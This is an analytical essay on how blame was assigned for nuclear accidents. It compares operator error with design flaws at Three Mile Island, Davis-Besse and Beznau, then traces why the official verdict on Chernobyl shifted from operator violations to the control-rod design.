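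Metropolitan Edison at first spread the blame. In the summer of 1979 it showed visitors a 15-minute film that attributed the accident to equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and "operator failures". But in March 1980 it and its parent company, General Public Utilities, sued Babcock and Wilcox. The activists' chronology puts the original claim at $500 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) described it as a $4 billion suit by the end. The utility's side also sued the federal government (Troutman, *General Public Utilities Corp. v. United States*). The utility had paid a fine for causing the accident and was now trying to recover its losses from the manufacturer and the regulator.

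The trial began in New York in late 1982, and Zewe, the shift supervisor, testified. In January 1983, after General Public Utilities presented its whole case, the two companies settled. Babcock and Wilcox agreed to give the utility up to $37 million in rebates on equipment and services it bought from the company over ten years. General Public Utilities said it would put the proceeds toward the cleanup.

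The settlement left no ruling on who had caused the accident. Even the full $37 million is less than 1 percent of $4 billion, and the utility had to keep buying from the manufacturer to receive it. These terms may reflect a claim that had gone badly in court, but companies also settle for other reasons, including legal costs and the wish to go on doing business.

The trial left about 7,400 pages of testimony and 478 exhibits. The NRC's chairman asked his staff whether any of it changed the agency's understanding of the accident. They concluded that it did not. Their review, released by Felton (1983), an NRC records official, describes the purpose of the litigation as "essentially to assess blame". The leader of the review had worked extensively on NUREG-0600, so the reviewers were not outsiders. They did acknowledge that the testimony gave them more appreciation of why the operators were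 confused, including the operators' worries that the chain reaction might restart and that one of the steam generators was leaking.

General Public Utilities maintained that an operator had fully restarted high pressure injection at about 5:41 a.m., more than half an hour before the water dropped below the top of the core. Other investigators held that this had not happened. The utility's own chronology based the claim solely on interviews with operators, although the company supported it at trial with an engineering analysis and an expert witness. The utility stood to gain from the claim because, if it was true, the crew had corrected its main mistake before the worst damage, and something else must have gone wrong afterward.

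### Later verdicts, and the crew's competence

The disagreement continued after the companies' lawsuit ended. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Christofer Mowry defended Babcock and Wilcox before a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying that every industry expert who had evaluated the accident attributed it to "operator error, not design". He conceded that the design could have been more robust. There was never such a consensus, since the Essex team had reached nearly the opposite conclusion within a year of the accident.

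Some later writers blame the design outright. Reason's *Who Caused Three Mile Island?* compares the accident to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which an energy analyst had also attributed to an incredible chain of human errors. It argues that one such chain proves nothing, but a second is a reason to examine the design, because good human factors engineering can make errors roughly a hundred times less likely. It then asks why the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, ignored those principles. The argument justifies looking for a design fault, though two accidents cannot show how much of the risk came from design. Blaming Babcock and Wilcox alone for the control room is also unfair, because the room was a compromise between the manufacturer, the utility, its parent company and the engineering firm.

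The American Nuclear Society's *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle* calls the blame on operators "misapplied" and puts part of the fault on the NRC, the only body that received every plant's reports and could have passed the lessons on. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, is more guarded. It attributes the accident to equipment failure combined with the operators' "inability" to understand the reactor's condition, which could equally be the result of a bad crew or a bad control room.

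The American Lawyer was much harsher about the people at the plant. In an April 1983 article about the lawsuit, it said that the operators had made "every conceivable miscalculation" and pushed wrong buttons on "amazingly resilient machinery" (reproduced in Three Mile Island Alert's *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*). The magazine also reported that the plant's operations chief had someone else take his licensing exam, and that his superiors sent the results to the NRC after learning of it. This is serious evidence about the plant's management, but it does not show that the four men on duty were incompetent. They also got some things right. They found and opened the closed feedwater valves, and Frederick had the sump pumps turned off.

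Kemeny told Congress that the plant's operators were "above average nationally and totally unprepared for the accident they faced". He called them above average because of their results in the NRC's examinations. But Marks explained at the same hearing that a candidate could fail the sections on emergency procedures and equipment and still pass overall, so good results are weak evidence that the crew could handle an emergency. The behavior of other crews whose relief valves stuck open is a better test.

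## Would another crew, or another design, have changed the result?

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, at least two other crews had dealt with a relief valve that stuck open. One also stopped high pressure injection, while the other closed the block valve within minutes. Comparing these crews with the one at Three Mile Island applies the substitution test, which keeps the situation the same and changes the people. The reverse test changes the situation instead, for example by giving the same pilots a different lever. If many competent people make an error and a redesign stops it, the error probably came from the situation.

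Organizations also use the substitution test to decide whom to discipline. Under guidance from Vietnam Airlines, peers of the person who made an error judge whether someone else, "equally motivated, competent and qualified", could have made the same error in similar circumstances. If so, the person is probably blameless. If not, the investigator should still look for causes such as poor training before considering negligence. The word "could" makes this version lenient, because a competent person could make almost any error once. It is more useful to know how often competent people make the error.

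Dekker distrusts tests of this kind. He argues in *Just culture* that culpability is not a fixed property of an act, and that who gets to draw the line between acceptable and culpable acts matters more than where it falls. His objection is strong when a panel of peers has to imagine what it would have done, already knowing the outcome, but weaker when other crews have faced the same stuck valve and there is a record of what they did.

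### The same valve at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, near Toledo, Ohio, had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor like the one at Three Mile Island. On September 24, 1977, while the plant was still in startup testing and running at about 9 percent of full power, it had a precursor event, an earlier, milder event that followed the same course as a later disaster. Soviet reactors also had precursors before Chernobyl, and a near-collision over Japan in 2001 preceded the Überlingen collision.

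The NRC's *Current Events* (1977), a bulletin on incidents at power plants, and the agency's inspection report describe the sequence of events. At 9:34 p.m. a false signal cut off the feedwater to one of the two steam generators. The operators did not notice, because their panel showed only the position the control system had commanded for the feedwater valve. The primary loop heated up and the relief valve opened. A relay was missing from the relief valve's control circuit, so the valve opened and closed nine times in rapid succession and then stuck open.

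High pressure injection started three minutes after the false signal. Three minutes later the pressurizer level looked normal, and the operators shut down the injection pumps. The coolant reached its boiling point about a minute and a half after that. The order was the same at Three Mile Island, where the pumps also ran for about three minutes and the coolant began to boil about a minute after Frederick cut them back. Steam in the reactor can't have misled either crew at first, because there was hardly any yet. Both crews were acting on the rule that the pressurizer must not fill up.

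Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that night, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that all five licensed operators involved either made the decision or went along with it. He adds that Babcock and Wilcox stressed the rule against overfilling so heavily that a candidate who broke it would fail the company's certification exam. Derivan published this account decades later, and in defending the crew at Three Mile Island he is also defending himself. NRC inspectors independently recorded that his crew had stopped the pumps, but the explanation is his own.

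The crew closed the block valve about 20 minutes into the event. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a later data sheet, gives the time as about 25 minutes. An alarm had signaled a hot discharge pipe within two minutes, and after six minutes a sump pump started in the containment building, which indicated that the drain tank's rupture disc had burst. Joseph Kelly, the Babcock and Wilcox engineer who investigated, told the President's Commission in July 1979 that he did not know which of these signs the crew had used to find the leak (*Transcript of Proceedings*, 1979). He had thought it more important to establish when they had closed the valve than why, so he never collected that information, which might have been the most useful to other crews.

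The operators did not turn the injection pumps back on when they found the leak. Derivan says the gauge reading and their training made them reluctant to do so, even after they understood why the gauge was off scale. They resumed injection only when the steam in the loop collapsed and the level fell, after 20 to 30 minutes without it.

They had enough time despite the delay because the reactor was new. The radioactive material that keeps fuel hot after a shutdown builds up as a reactor runs, and this one had produced only about as much energy as it would in one day at full power. A crew that made the same mistakes at Three Mile Island would have had much less time to correct them.

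The NRC did not publicly call any of this operator error. In its bulletin, it listed the event under "valve malfunctions", did not mention that the crew had stopped the pumps, and concluded that apart from the faulty equipment the plant had worked as designed. The same issue had a heading for operator error, but it covered an event at another plant, where someone left a valve open during a test and sprayed water into the containment building. After inspecting Davis-Besse, the agency cited the utility for one deficiency, in its records of temporary wiring changes. Derivan recalls, however, that the NRC's regional office was unhappy that the utility's own report did not call the decision to stop injection an error. He says the report's main author had been in the control room and thought the decision was correct.

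Two years after the event at Davis-Besse, the President's Commission called much the same action "the major factor" in the accident at Three Mile Island. This is good evidence for Perrow's claim that decisions become errors in retrospect. But the decision was also dangerous at Davis-Besse, and the public account left it out.

### A faster response at Beznau

Westinghouse, a competitor of Babcock and Wilcox, designed the reactor at the Beznau plant in Switzerland. On August 20, 1974, one of the plant's two turbines shut down. Valves that should have released the surplus steam stayed closed because of a wiring mistake made during maintenance, so the pressure rose and two relief valves opened. The cast-iron frame of one relief valve had a hidden flaw and broke, so the valve could not close.

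The reactor shut down automatically 49 seconds after the disturbance began. Steam then formed in the loop and the pressurizer filled up, as it later did at Three Mile Island. But the operator recognized the failure and closed the block valve two or three minutes after the shutdown. Ross (1979), in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*, collected Westinghouse's investigation, the plant owner's account and a memo by Ashok Thadani of the NRC staff. Thadani noted that the operator had a direct indication that the relief valve was open, from a switch on its stem. The operator could also see the pressure and temperature rising in the tank that caught the steam.

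At Beznau, the injection pumps did not start during the leak, so the operator never had to decide whether to leave them running. The automatic system started them only when both the pressure and the pressurizer level were low, and the open valve kept the level high. The pumps came on 11 minutes after the reactor shut down, when the leak had already stopped and the level had dropped to 5 percent. Thadani could not say when they would have started if the operator had missed the open valve.

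The designers of the automatic system at Beznau assumed that pressure and level would fall together in a leak, the same assumption that misled the operators at Three Mile Island. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told American plants of this type to change that design. The automatic system responded correctly at Three Mile Island and the operators were wrong, but at Beznau a person stopped the leak after the emergency cooling had not responded.

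| | Beznau, 1974 | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor design | Westinghouse | Babcock and Wilcox | Babcock and Wilcox |
| Power | 76% when the reactor shut down | About 9% | About 97% |
| Relief valve indicator | Showed the valve's actual position | None | Showed only the electrical signal to the valve |
| Injection started | 11 minutes after the reactor shut down, with the leak already closed | After 3 minutes | After about 2 minutes |
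| First wrong step during the leak | None recorded | Stopped injection after 6 minutes | Cut injection after 4 to 5 minutes |
| Block valve closed | 2 to 3 minutes after the reactor shut down | After 20 to 25 minutes | After 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Outcome | Broken valve and pipe supports | Spilled coolant, damaged insulation | Core partly melted |

### How the Three Mile Island crew compares

The crew's first mistake passes the substitution test fairly well. Both Babcock and Wilcox crews stopped or cut injection about three minutes after it started, for the same reason, so Frederick was probably not unusually careless. But people in one control room influence one another, so each crew counts as only one case, and the same company had helped to train both. The comparison therefore suggests that the mistake came from what operators had learned, but it cannot show that a well-trained operator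 would have done the same.

The failure to find the leak is harder to excuse. If the operators at Three Mile Island had closed the block valve after 20 minutes, they would have had almost two more hours before the water dropped below the top of the core. They would still have needed to put water back, which the Davis-Besse crew was slow to do. Finding a stuck valve also seems to have been within most crews' ability. The NRC's *Issue 70*, an assessment of these valves' reliability, estimates from operating experience before Three Mile Island that operators failed to close the block valve about 29 percent of the time.

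But the situations were not the same. Davis-Besse's operators had no indicator light that could have led them to think the relief valve was closed. At Three Mile Island the discharge pipe had been hot for a long time, so a high temperature reading there was less alarming. The rupture disc also burst about nine minutes sooner at Davis-Besse. Both crews had trouble with feedwater, but only the crew at Three Mile Island had lost both steam generators. These differences could explain some of the delay, but they are unlikely to explain all two hours of it, given the six feet of water in the sump.

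Beznau shows that an operator could identify a stuck valve quickly at high power. It is weak evidence that the operator there was better than Frederick or Zewe, because Beznau also had a better indicator. Separating the effect of the operator from that of the indicator would require testing similar crews with different indicators.

### The warnings that never reached Three Mile Island

After the event at Davis-Besse, Kelly described it to about thirty colleagues at Babcock and Wilcox. One of them, Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, told him afterward that stopping injection in other circumstances could have damaged the core. After Davis-Besse had another event involving high pressure injection on October 23, 1977, Kelly asked the company's simulator instructors what they were teaching.

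The instructors assured Kelly that they told operators to check the pressurizer level, the pressure and the temperature before stopping the pumps. None of them could understand why the Davis-Besse crew had acted as it did. Kelly still wanted to be sure that the company's written guidance matched what the instructors taught. On November 1 he sent a memo to seven people, including the managers of training and of safety analysis. He proposed guidelines for operators and said he would appreciate the recipients' thoughts. None of them replied. Kelly could have used a formal system for raising safety concerns, which would have brought in the licensing department, but he was not sure that the problem was serious enough.

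The only reply came from Frank Walters, an engineer in the department that dealt with customers. He wrote that the Davis-Besse operators had "responded in a correct manner" considering how they had been trained. He also wrote that he assumed, and operators were taught, that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a loss-of-coolant accident. Kelly had just investigated an accident in which they moved in opposite directions. He told the President's Commission that he had found the letter confusing and thought Walters had misunderstood him. He took the problem to Dunn without going back to Walters or the instructors to find out whether he or Walters was right about the training.

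Walters's letter is probably the best evidence about the training, because he wrote it more than a year before Three Mile Island, when the company had no disaster to explain. The evidence on the other side is Kelly's recollection of what the instructors told him, and his statement that the company's simulator drills included cases in which level and pressure diverged. Bruce Babbitt, a member of the Commission, told Kelly that his account of the instructors' assurances sounded "too pat". The instructors may have taught the right rule, but the Davis-Besse crew had not absorbed it, and neither had an engineer at the company who had talked to the training staff.

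Derivan thinks Kelly's memo was also partly to blame. Kelly wrote that the operators had stopped injection without regard to pressure, but did not explain that the level had risen because the coolant was boiling. A busy manager could have taken this as a complaint about one crew. Derivan himself thinks Babcock and Wilcox taught the right response to leaks from the water-filled part of the system, but did not understand leaks from the steam at the top of the pressurizer. He compares the operators to drivers trained on a simulator that models ice wrongly, who can pass the test only by steering the wrong way in a skid.

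Dunn (1978) stated the problem much more forcefully in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*. On February 9, 1978, he told the company's licensing manager that the Davis-Besse crew had kept losing water while the pressurizer indicated a high level. He thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power and had been running for some time. He added that the company had not given operators enough information about recovering from a leak.

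Dunn proposed that operators should stop high pressure injection in only two situations. In one, the low pressure pumps, which take over after a large leak, had spent ten minutes supplying more water than the high pressure pumps could. In the other, the pressure had returned to its normal level of about 2,200 psi and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than normal. At Three Mile Island, the pressure was around 1,300 psi about a minute after Frederick cut the flow. An operator following Dunn's rule would have left the pumps on without needing to know that the relief valve was open or why the pressurizer was full.

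Later that month Dunn wrote again that he and the customer department had agreed on the wording. Kelly thought the matter was settled, but the operators at Three Mile Island had received no new instructions when the accident happened, thirteen months after Dunn's first memo.

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had reached the same concern through analysis. In a report on very small leaks in Babcock and Wilcox reactors, he warned that the pressurizer could appear full while the reactor was losing water, which might lead operators to stop injection too soon. The authority sent his report to Babcock and Wilcox in 1978, but that did not change the operators' instructions either. Westinghouse's investigators had described the same effect at Beznau within two weeks of the event in 1974. The NRC's staff got the details from Swiss officials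 by telephone in May 1979, and Ross sent the reports to American reactor operators that September. A few people in the industry therefore did understand this kind of leak, though none of them was running a reactor, and Derivan goes too far when he suggests that nobody did.

At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors attributed the delay in finding the stuck relief valve to the lack of an indicator, and the utility installed a light. But the light showed the position of the solenoid, the electrical part that operates the small pilot valve, which in turn controls the relief valve. The pilot valve had jammed mechanically, so such a light might well have gone out while the relief valve stayed open. The light at Three Mile Island had much the same weakness.

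A written warning alone would probably not have been enough. Dunn's rule was simple, and it would have changed the decision that did the most harm. But the Davis-Besse crew hesitated to restart the pumps even after finding the leak. A new paragraph in a procedure would have contradicted years of training, so the company would probably have had to drill operators on the new rule in the simulator as hard as it had on the old one.

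### Keeping the people and changing the controls

The best-known use of the mirror-image test is Chapanis's work on the B-17 bomber. Pilots almost stopped confusing the flap and landing-gear controls once the handles had different shapes. New handles do not make pilots more careful, so the quality of the pilots can hardly explain the drop in errors. Pilots of the C-47 transport, whose two controls were separated and worked differently, did not make this error.

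In about half of the 460 accounts that Fitts and Jones reviewed, the pilot had mistaken one control for another. These accounts are weaker evidence because they depend on what pilots remembered and chose to report, and they do not show how often pilots used the same controls correctly. The cockpit results also have limited bearing on nuclear operators. Frederick did what he meant to do, so an improved panel would have helped only by changing what he believed.

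A study in a Norwegian simulator came much closer to his situation. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports how fourteen crews of nuclear operators handled simulated accidents at Halden, where researchers were testing methods for predicting human error. In one accident, the crews had to open a relief valve to lower the pressure and then close it again, but the valve stayed partly open. The panel correctly showed the valve as open for seven crews, and all seven ordered the block valve closed within five minutes. The panel showed it as closed for the other seven, and none of them did so.

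If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling among the crews with the false reading would have been about 1 in 3,400. This is strong evidence that a false "closed" light can hide a leak from competent operators for several minutes, but it doesn't show that the light could hide one for two hours. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, the final report on the project, explains that clearer signs of a leak would have appeared after the five minutes were up. Pressure was also rising for most of the crews, as it should after a valve closes, whereas at Three Mile Island it kept falling. The experiment supports the Three Mile Island crew's initial trust in the light but is not evidence about what they did after 4:20.

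Another of the accidents tested how crews responded to false gauge readings. The crews lost all feedwater and had to cool the reactor by opening the relief valves and pumping in water. The procedure required them to start this once two of the three steam generators fell below 12 percent. With working gauges, all ten crews in the analysis started in time. In a harder version, two gauges stuck above 12 percent, and a weak pump made it tempting to keep trying to restore the feedwater. Seven of the ten crews started only after the steam generators had run dry, though all seven did so within the next 25 minutes.

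Of the three crews that succeeded, only one did so by working out that the gauges were wrong. The other two had let the pressure rise, which happened to trigger a different instruction to start. In two of the crews that failed, someone suspected the gauges, but the crew was busy trying to restore the feedwater. In one of these, the operators were suspicious and the supervisor disagreed. So the equipment had a large effect, but the people in the crew still mattered. An investigator who sees only one crew fail cannot tell how much each contributed.

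### The redesigns after 1979

After Three Mile Island, American plants had to install indicators of the relief valve's actual position and displays showing how close the coolant was to boiling. The industry also rewrote its emergency procedures. Under the old ones, operators had to identify the accident before they could choose the right procedure. The new ones are based on symptoms, such as pressure and temperature readings, so operators can protect the core before they know what has gone wrong.

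These changes address the weaknesses that investigators had found. But a procedure based on symptoms depends on accurate instruments. The Halden crews with the stuck gauges had such a procedure, and the reading that should have prompted them to act never appeared. They had to notice that the gauges were wrong and depart from the literal instruction, which is hard for people who have learned to follow procedures closely.

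There is little evidence that the redesigns reduced errors at real plants. In *Issue 70*, the NRC used a failure rate of 5 percent for operators closing the block valve after 1979, down from 29 percent before. The agency got the lower rate by assuming that the new indicators and training had improved operators' performance by 83 percent, not by counting their errors. It then calculated that a stuck relief valve would cause an uncontrolled leak about once in 900 years of operating a reactor, whereas the same calculation with the old failure rate gives about once in 170 years.

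The NRC also considered having the block valve close automatically instead of relying on the operator. It had already decided that this change was not necessary by itself, but included it in a larger package of possible improvements. It estimated that an automatic system would fail about once in 500 times, based on 486 tests with no failures. That estimate makes automation look about 25 times as reliable as a person. However, tests of this kind mostly show whether equipment responds to its signal. They are much less likely to reveal a wrong assumption about when the signal should come, like the one that delayed the injection pumps at Beznau.

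New rules can also contain wrong assumptions. After the accident, operators were instructed to keep injecting water, and Perrow reports that this proved dangerous at another plant and led to a revision. The danger is plausible because, without a leak or with a very small one, the pumps fill the whole system and force water through relief valves that normally release steam. At Beznau, the investigators thought a rush of water through the relief line was a likely cause of the damage to its supports, one of which had been torn from the floor. Kelly testified that leaving the pumps on at Davis-Besse or Three Mile Island, however, would have done no real harm, because the water would have gone in and out through the open valve.

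The old fear of overfilling therefore had a sound basis, and a rule to keep injecting whatever happened would have replaced one habit with another. Perrow takes such cases as a sign that each fix in a complex system creates new dangers. This difficulty seems more manageable, because Dunn's 1978 proposal already specified when operators could safely stop the pumps and when they had to leave them on.

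## Why did the official verdict on Chernobyl change?

The first official verdict on Chernobyl, in 1986, was that the operators had broken rules and switched off safety systems. By 1992 the experts who had endorsed it accepted that one of the rules had never existed and that the blocked safety systems would not have saved the reactor. They also thought the emergency shutdown had probably helped destroy it.

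These experts were the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Four months after the accident, Soviet scientists presented their account at a meeting in Vienna. The written version, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues, 1986), gave the prime cause as "an extremely improbable combination of violations" of instructions and rules by the staff. INSAG largely accepted this in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. INSAG changed its mind in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, which also reprinted two Soviet reports. A commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had joined the Soviet nuclear regulator, wrote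 one of them. A working group led by Armen Abagyan, who ran a research institute for nuclear plant operation, wrote the other.

### How a shutdown could raise the power

The reactor that exploded was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows through more than 1,600 fuel channels and boils there to make steam. Graphite around the channels slows down neutrons, the particles that sustain the chain reaction, so that they split more uranium. In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, water slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens when the water boils. In an RBMK, water mainly absorbs neutrons. When it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer of them while the graphite continues to slow them down, so the chain reaction speeds up. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "voids" are steam bubbles.

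This effect feeds on itself, because more power makes more steam, which raises the power further. Hotter fuel weakens the chain reaction, and near full power this outweighed the effect of the steam. At low power, a small rise in power produces a much larger increase in the volume of steam, so below about 20 percent of full power the effect of the steam could outweigh that of the fuel.

A reactor is controllable only because a small fraction of its neutrons, called beta, appear after a delay. Physicists also use beta as a unit of reactivity, which measures how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow. If reactivity exceeds one beta, the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that if the core lost its water, reactivity would rise to two beta and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down.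 According to Shteynberg's commission, calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 showed that reactivity would rise to five beta, enough for power to increase uncontrollably.

Operators controlled the reactor with 211 rods that absorb neutrons. The operating reactivity margin is the extra reactivity the reactor would gain if they pulled out all the rods, expressed as a number of standard rods. When the margin is low, most rods are near the top of the core and have a long way to travel before they absorb much. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 1991 that operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 rods and had to shut down below 15. He and his colleagues thought these limits were meant to help them keep the power evenly spread through a very large core.

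The margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work, because of how the rods were built. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods and kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. The graphite was shorter than the core, so a fully raised rod had 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core and sped up the chain reaction there before the absorber arrived. This effect is called the positive scram, "scram" being the industry's word for an emergency shutdown. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

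Shteynberg's commission cited calculations, made after the accident, showing that the effect of a shutdown depended heavily on the margin. With a margin of about 30 rods, a shutdown reduced reactivity strongly. With 15 rods, it removed less than one beta in the first six seconds. With 7 rods, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

### The test

The staff wanted to know whether a turbine cut off from its steam could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down, until the diesel generators started. Earlier tests had failed because the voltage dropped too soon. The plan was to run this test with the reactor producing 700 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, compared with 3,200 at full power.

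The operators began to reduce power early on April 25, 1986. At 2 p.m., with the reactor at about half power, the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to postpone the test, and they did not resume the reduction until 11:10 p.m. At 12:28 a.m., while the operator was switching from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 MW to 30. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a reactor's power drops, made it harder to raise the power again. The operators pulled out more control rods and by about 1 a.m. had steadied the reactor at 200 MW. They then started two more cooling pumps, so that all eight were running.

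At 1:23:04 the operators cut off the turbine's steam, and the four pumps it was powering began to slow. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed AZ-5, the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms signaled that the power was too high and rising too fast. The reactor exploded within ten seconds of the button press.

### Six alleged violations

Abagyan and colleagues listed six dangerous violations, and INSAG repeated the substance of all six in 1986.

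| Alleged violation | INSAG-1 and the Soviet report, 1986 | INSAG-7 and Shteynberg's commission | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling switched off | Broke the rules and removed a chance to limit the damage | The chief engineer could authorize it and had done so, but 11 hours was far too long | None |
| Running below 700 MW | Safety procedures forbade it | No such rule existed, though there should have been one | Made the reactor less stable |
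| Shutdown on loss of both turbines blocked | "This trip would have saved the reactor" | Procedures required the block at low power | Probably none, since the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Steam-drum protection blocked | A serious violation, to keep the test going | The low-water shutdown still worked, at a lower setting than the rules prescribed; no blame for the pressure shutdown | None |
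| All eight pumps running | Flow exceeded approved levels | No rule forbade using all eight, but some exceeded their flow limits | Added to the instability, but the pumps did not fail first |
| Reactivity margin too low | The operators ignored a clear warning | The violation was real, but the operators probably did not know the figure or how much it mattered | Large: it made the shutdown dangerous |

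The supposed ban on running below 700 MW came from remarks Soviet experts made to INSAG in the week after the meeting. The limit on the margin was real, but Abagyan and colleagues gave it as 30 rods, which became the minimum only after the accident. The limit at the time was 15. The operators had about 8 rods in reserve, so they did violate it, but by about 7 rods rather than the 22 implied by the 1986 account.

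INSAG-1's most damaging charge was that the operator kept the reactor running after a computer printout showed, just before the test, that too few rods remained in reserve. INSAG-1 said he should have shut it down instantly. Shteynberg's commission found that nobody in the control room had this result, so the operators could not have disregarded it. At 1:22:30 the computer had recorded the raw data on magnetic tape but had not calculated the margin. Specialists did that after the accident, on similar equipment at the Smolensk plant, and got a figure of 8 rods. The operators could still have guessed that the margin was falling, since they had been pulling out rods to make up for the xenon. INSAG thought they probably knew it was falling.

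Not all the corrections favor the operators, and some are uncertain. Shteynberg's commission still counted switching off the emergency cooling as a violation of operating procedures, whereas INSAG accepted that it was permissible. The cause of the drop to 30 MW is unclear. INSAG-1 blamed the operator, and INSAG later withdrew that claim because the commission had referred to an unknown cause. But elsewhere in its report the commission wrote that the control engineer had failed to correct an imbalance quickly enough.

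The pumps are the hardest item to judge. In INSAG-7 the group suggested that the high flow had caused boiling at or near the bottom of the core, where a disturbance would have been especially dangerous. Shteynberg's commission, in the same volume, placed the steam only in the upper part. The calculations Dyatlov published in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 agree with the commission. The commission did think the extra flow had made the lower part of the core more likely to run away, but it gave more weight to the low power. It also cited a study by the pumps' designers, who found no sign that the pumps had failed before the power surge.

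### Why the blocked systems would not have helped

The automatic shutdowns the operators had blocked inserted control rods into the core, as the AZ-5 button did. If the turbine shutdown had been active, it would have inserted them when the operators cut off the steam, 36 seconds before one of them pressed the button. The rods would have started from much the same positions, with the same water beneath them. INSAG therefore withdrew its claim that this shutdown would have saved the reactor. INSAG had also said in 1986 that the operator should have shut the reactor down as soon as he saw the printout, but that probably wouldn't have saved it either.

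Shteynberg's commission thought that from about 12:30 a.m., almost an hour before the explosion, the operators might have been unable to use the emergency shutdown without damaging the core, but it wanted further studies to confirm this. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system would have saved the core if the operators had left it alone. Chernobyl had no such system by the time the test began, so it is doubtful whether the accident was an override disaster at all.

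INSAG called the shutdown "probably a decisive contributory factor" in the explosion but said that nobody knew for certain what had started the power surge. Shteynberg's commission went further and named the pressing of the shutdown button as the initiating event. Its best evidence is the order of events. In the 1986 Soviet account, the power was already rising slowly before the operator pressed the button, and this may have prompted him to do so. The commission found no such increase in the records. An automatic controller was compensating for the slowing pumps, and the first power alarms came three seconds after he pressed the button.

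In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow laboratory with scientific responsibility for the RBMK, compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data. Only the effect of the rods was consistent with the data. The other causes considered included sabotage, hydrogen explosions, burst pipes and failing pumps. The commission had no complete mathematical model of the accident and had to combine partial calculations by different institutes, so INSAG's "probably" seems fair. INSAG also thought that whether the rods caused the accident mattered less than it might appear, because the flaw could have caused it even if something else did.

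It is also uncertain why the operator pressed the button. Shteynberg's commission wrote in 1991 that it could not establish the reason. Dyatlov, who was about ten meters away, said in Nuclear Engineering International that the room was quiet and that the staff had agreed beforehand to shut the reactor down as part of the test. Decades later, in an interview with the same magazine, Shteynberg said without qualification that the test was complete and the operator was simply shutting the reactor down. He did not say what had removed his earlier doubt. This account fits the absence of any alarm before the button was pressed. If it is right, the operator was carrying out a routine step and not trying to stop an emergency.

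### What the Soviet delegation left out

Soviet specialists suspected the rods almost at once. On May 1, 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov. He blamed the design of the core, not the operators, and a week later he wrote to the country's leaders. At the end of May a group of Ministry of Power experts, including Abagyan, also named the "fundamentally faulty design" of the rods among the causes. But in June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a council of scientists and officials. Shteynberg's commission reports that the council reduced all the causes to staff errors.

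The August report followed that line, although Abagyan co-wrote it. It did disclose the positive void coefficient. The only trace of the positive scram is in a list of planned improvements, where Abagyan and colleagues explained that plants would keep every rod at least 1.2 meters inside the core to prevent the chain reaction from growing in the lower part of the core as the rods came down. Readers who already knew about the flaw would recognize it there, but others would be much less likely to, because Abagyan and colleagues never connected it with the accident.

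INSAG was badly placed to notice the omission. It wrote its report in a week, with Soviet experts present to clarify points, and the IAEA's catalogue calls the result an "agreed report". INSAG warned in 1986 that the report was unlikely to be right in every detail, and later explained that it had had no evidence to check whether the operating rules suited the reactor. Its endorsement therefore added little independent support to the Soviet account.

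The flaw came to light partly because some analysts could not reproduce the power surge with steam alone, as the Soviet explanation required. They looked for another mechanism, and a few in the West proposed the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987.

Shteynberg's investigation began after he told the head of the regulator in 1989 that the Vienna account was wrong. He says in the interview that the Kurchatov Institute and the reactor's design bureau refused to hand over the recorded data. His team got it from the files of the criminal case, which the Soviet Supreme Court kept in a separate room because they were radioactive. He also says many specialists inside the nuclear ministry helped him, and that he relied heavily on their calculations.

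The reason for the omission is less well documented. Shteynberg says the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, had concluded by the summer of 1986 that the designers had made serious errors. He assumes that the ministry responsible for the RBMK then persuaded the government to protect the reputation of Soviet nuclear power, but he admits that he does not know. The ministry had a motive because, like Babcock and Wilcox after Three Mile Island, it was responsible for a reactor design that it wanted to keep in use elsewhere.

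### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

The designers had at least two earlier chances to learn about these dangers. On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, at Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but a ministry commission asked for more work on how the reactor would behave if its water turned rapidly to steam, and the Kurchatov Institute wanted a faster shutdown system. Dyatlov writes in Nuclear Engineering International that in 1976 experts recommended lowering the void coefficient and redesigning the rods. The staff at Chernobyl never learned the real nature of the Leningrad accident.

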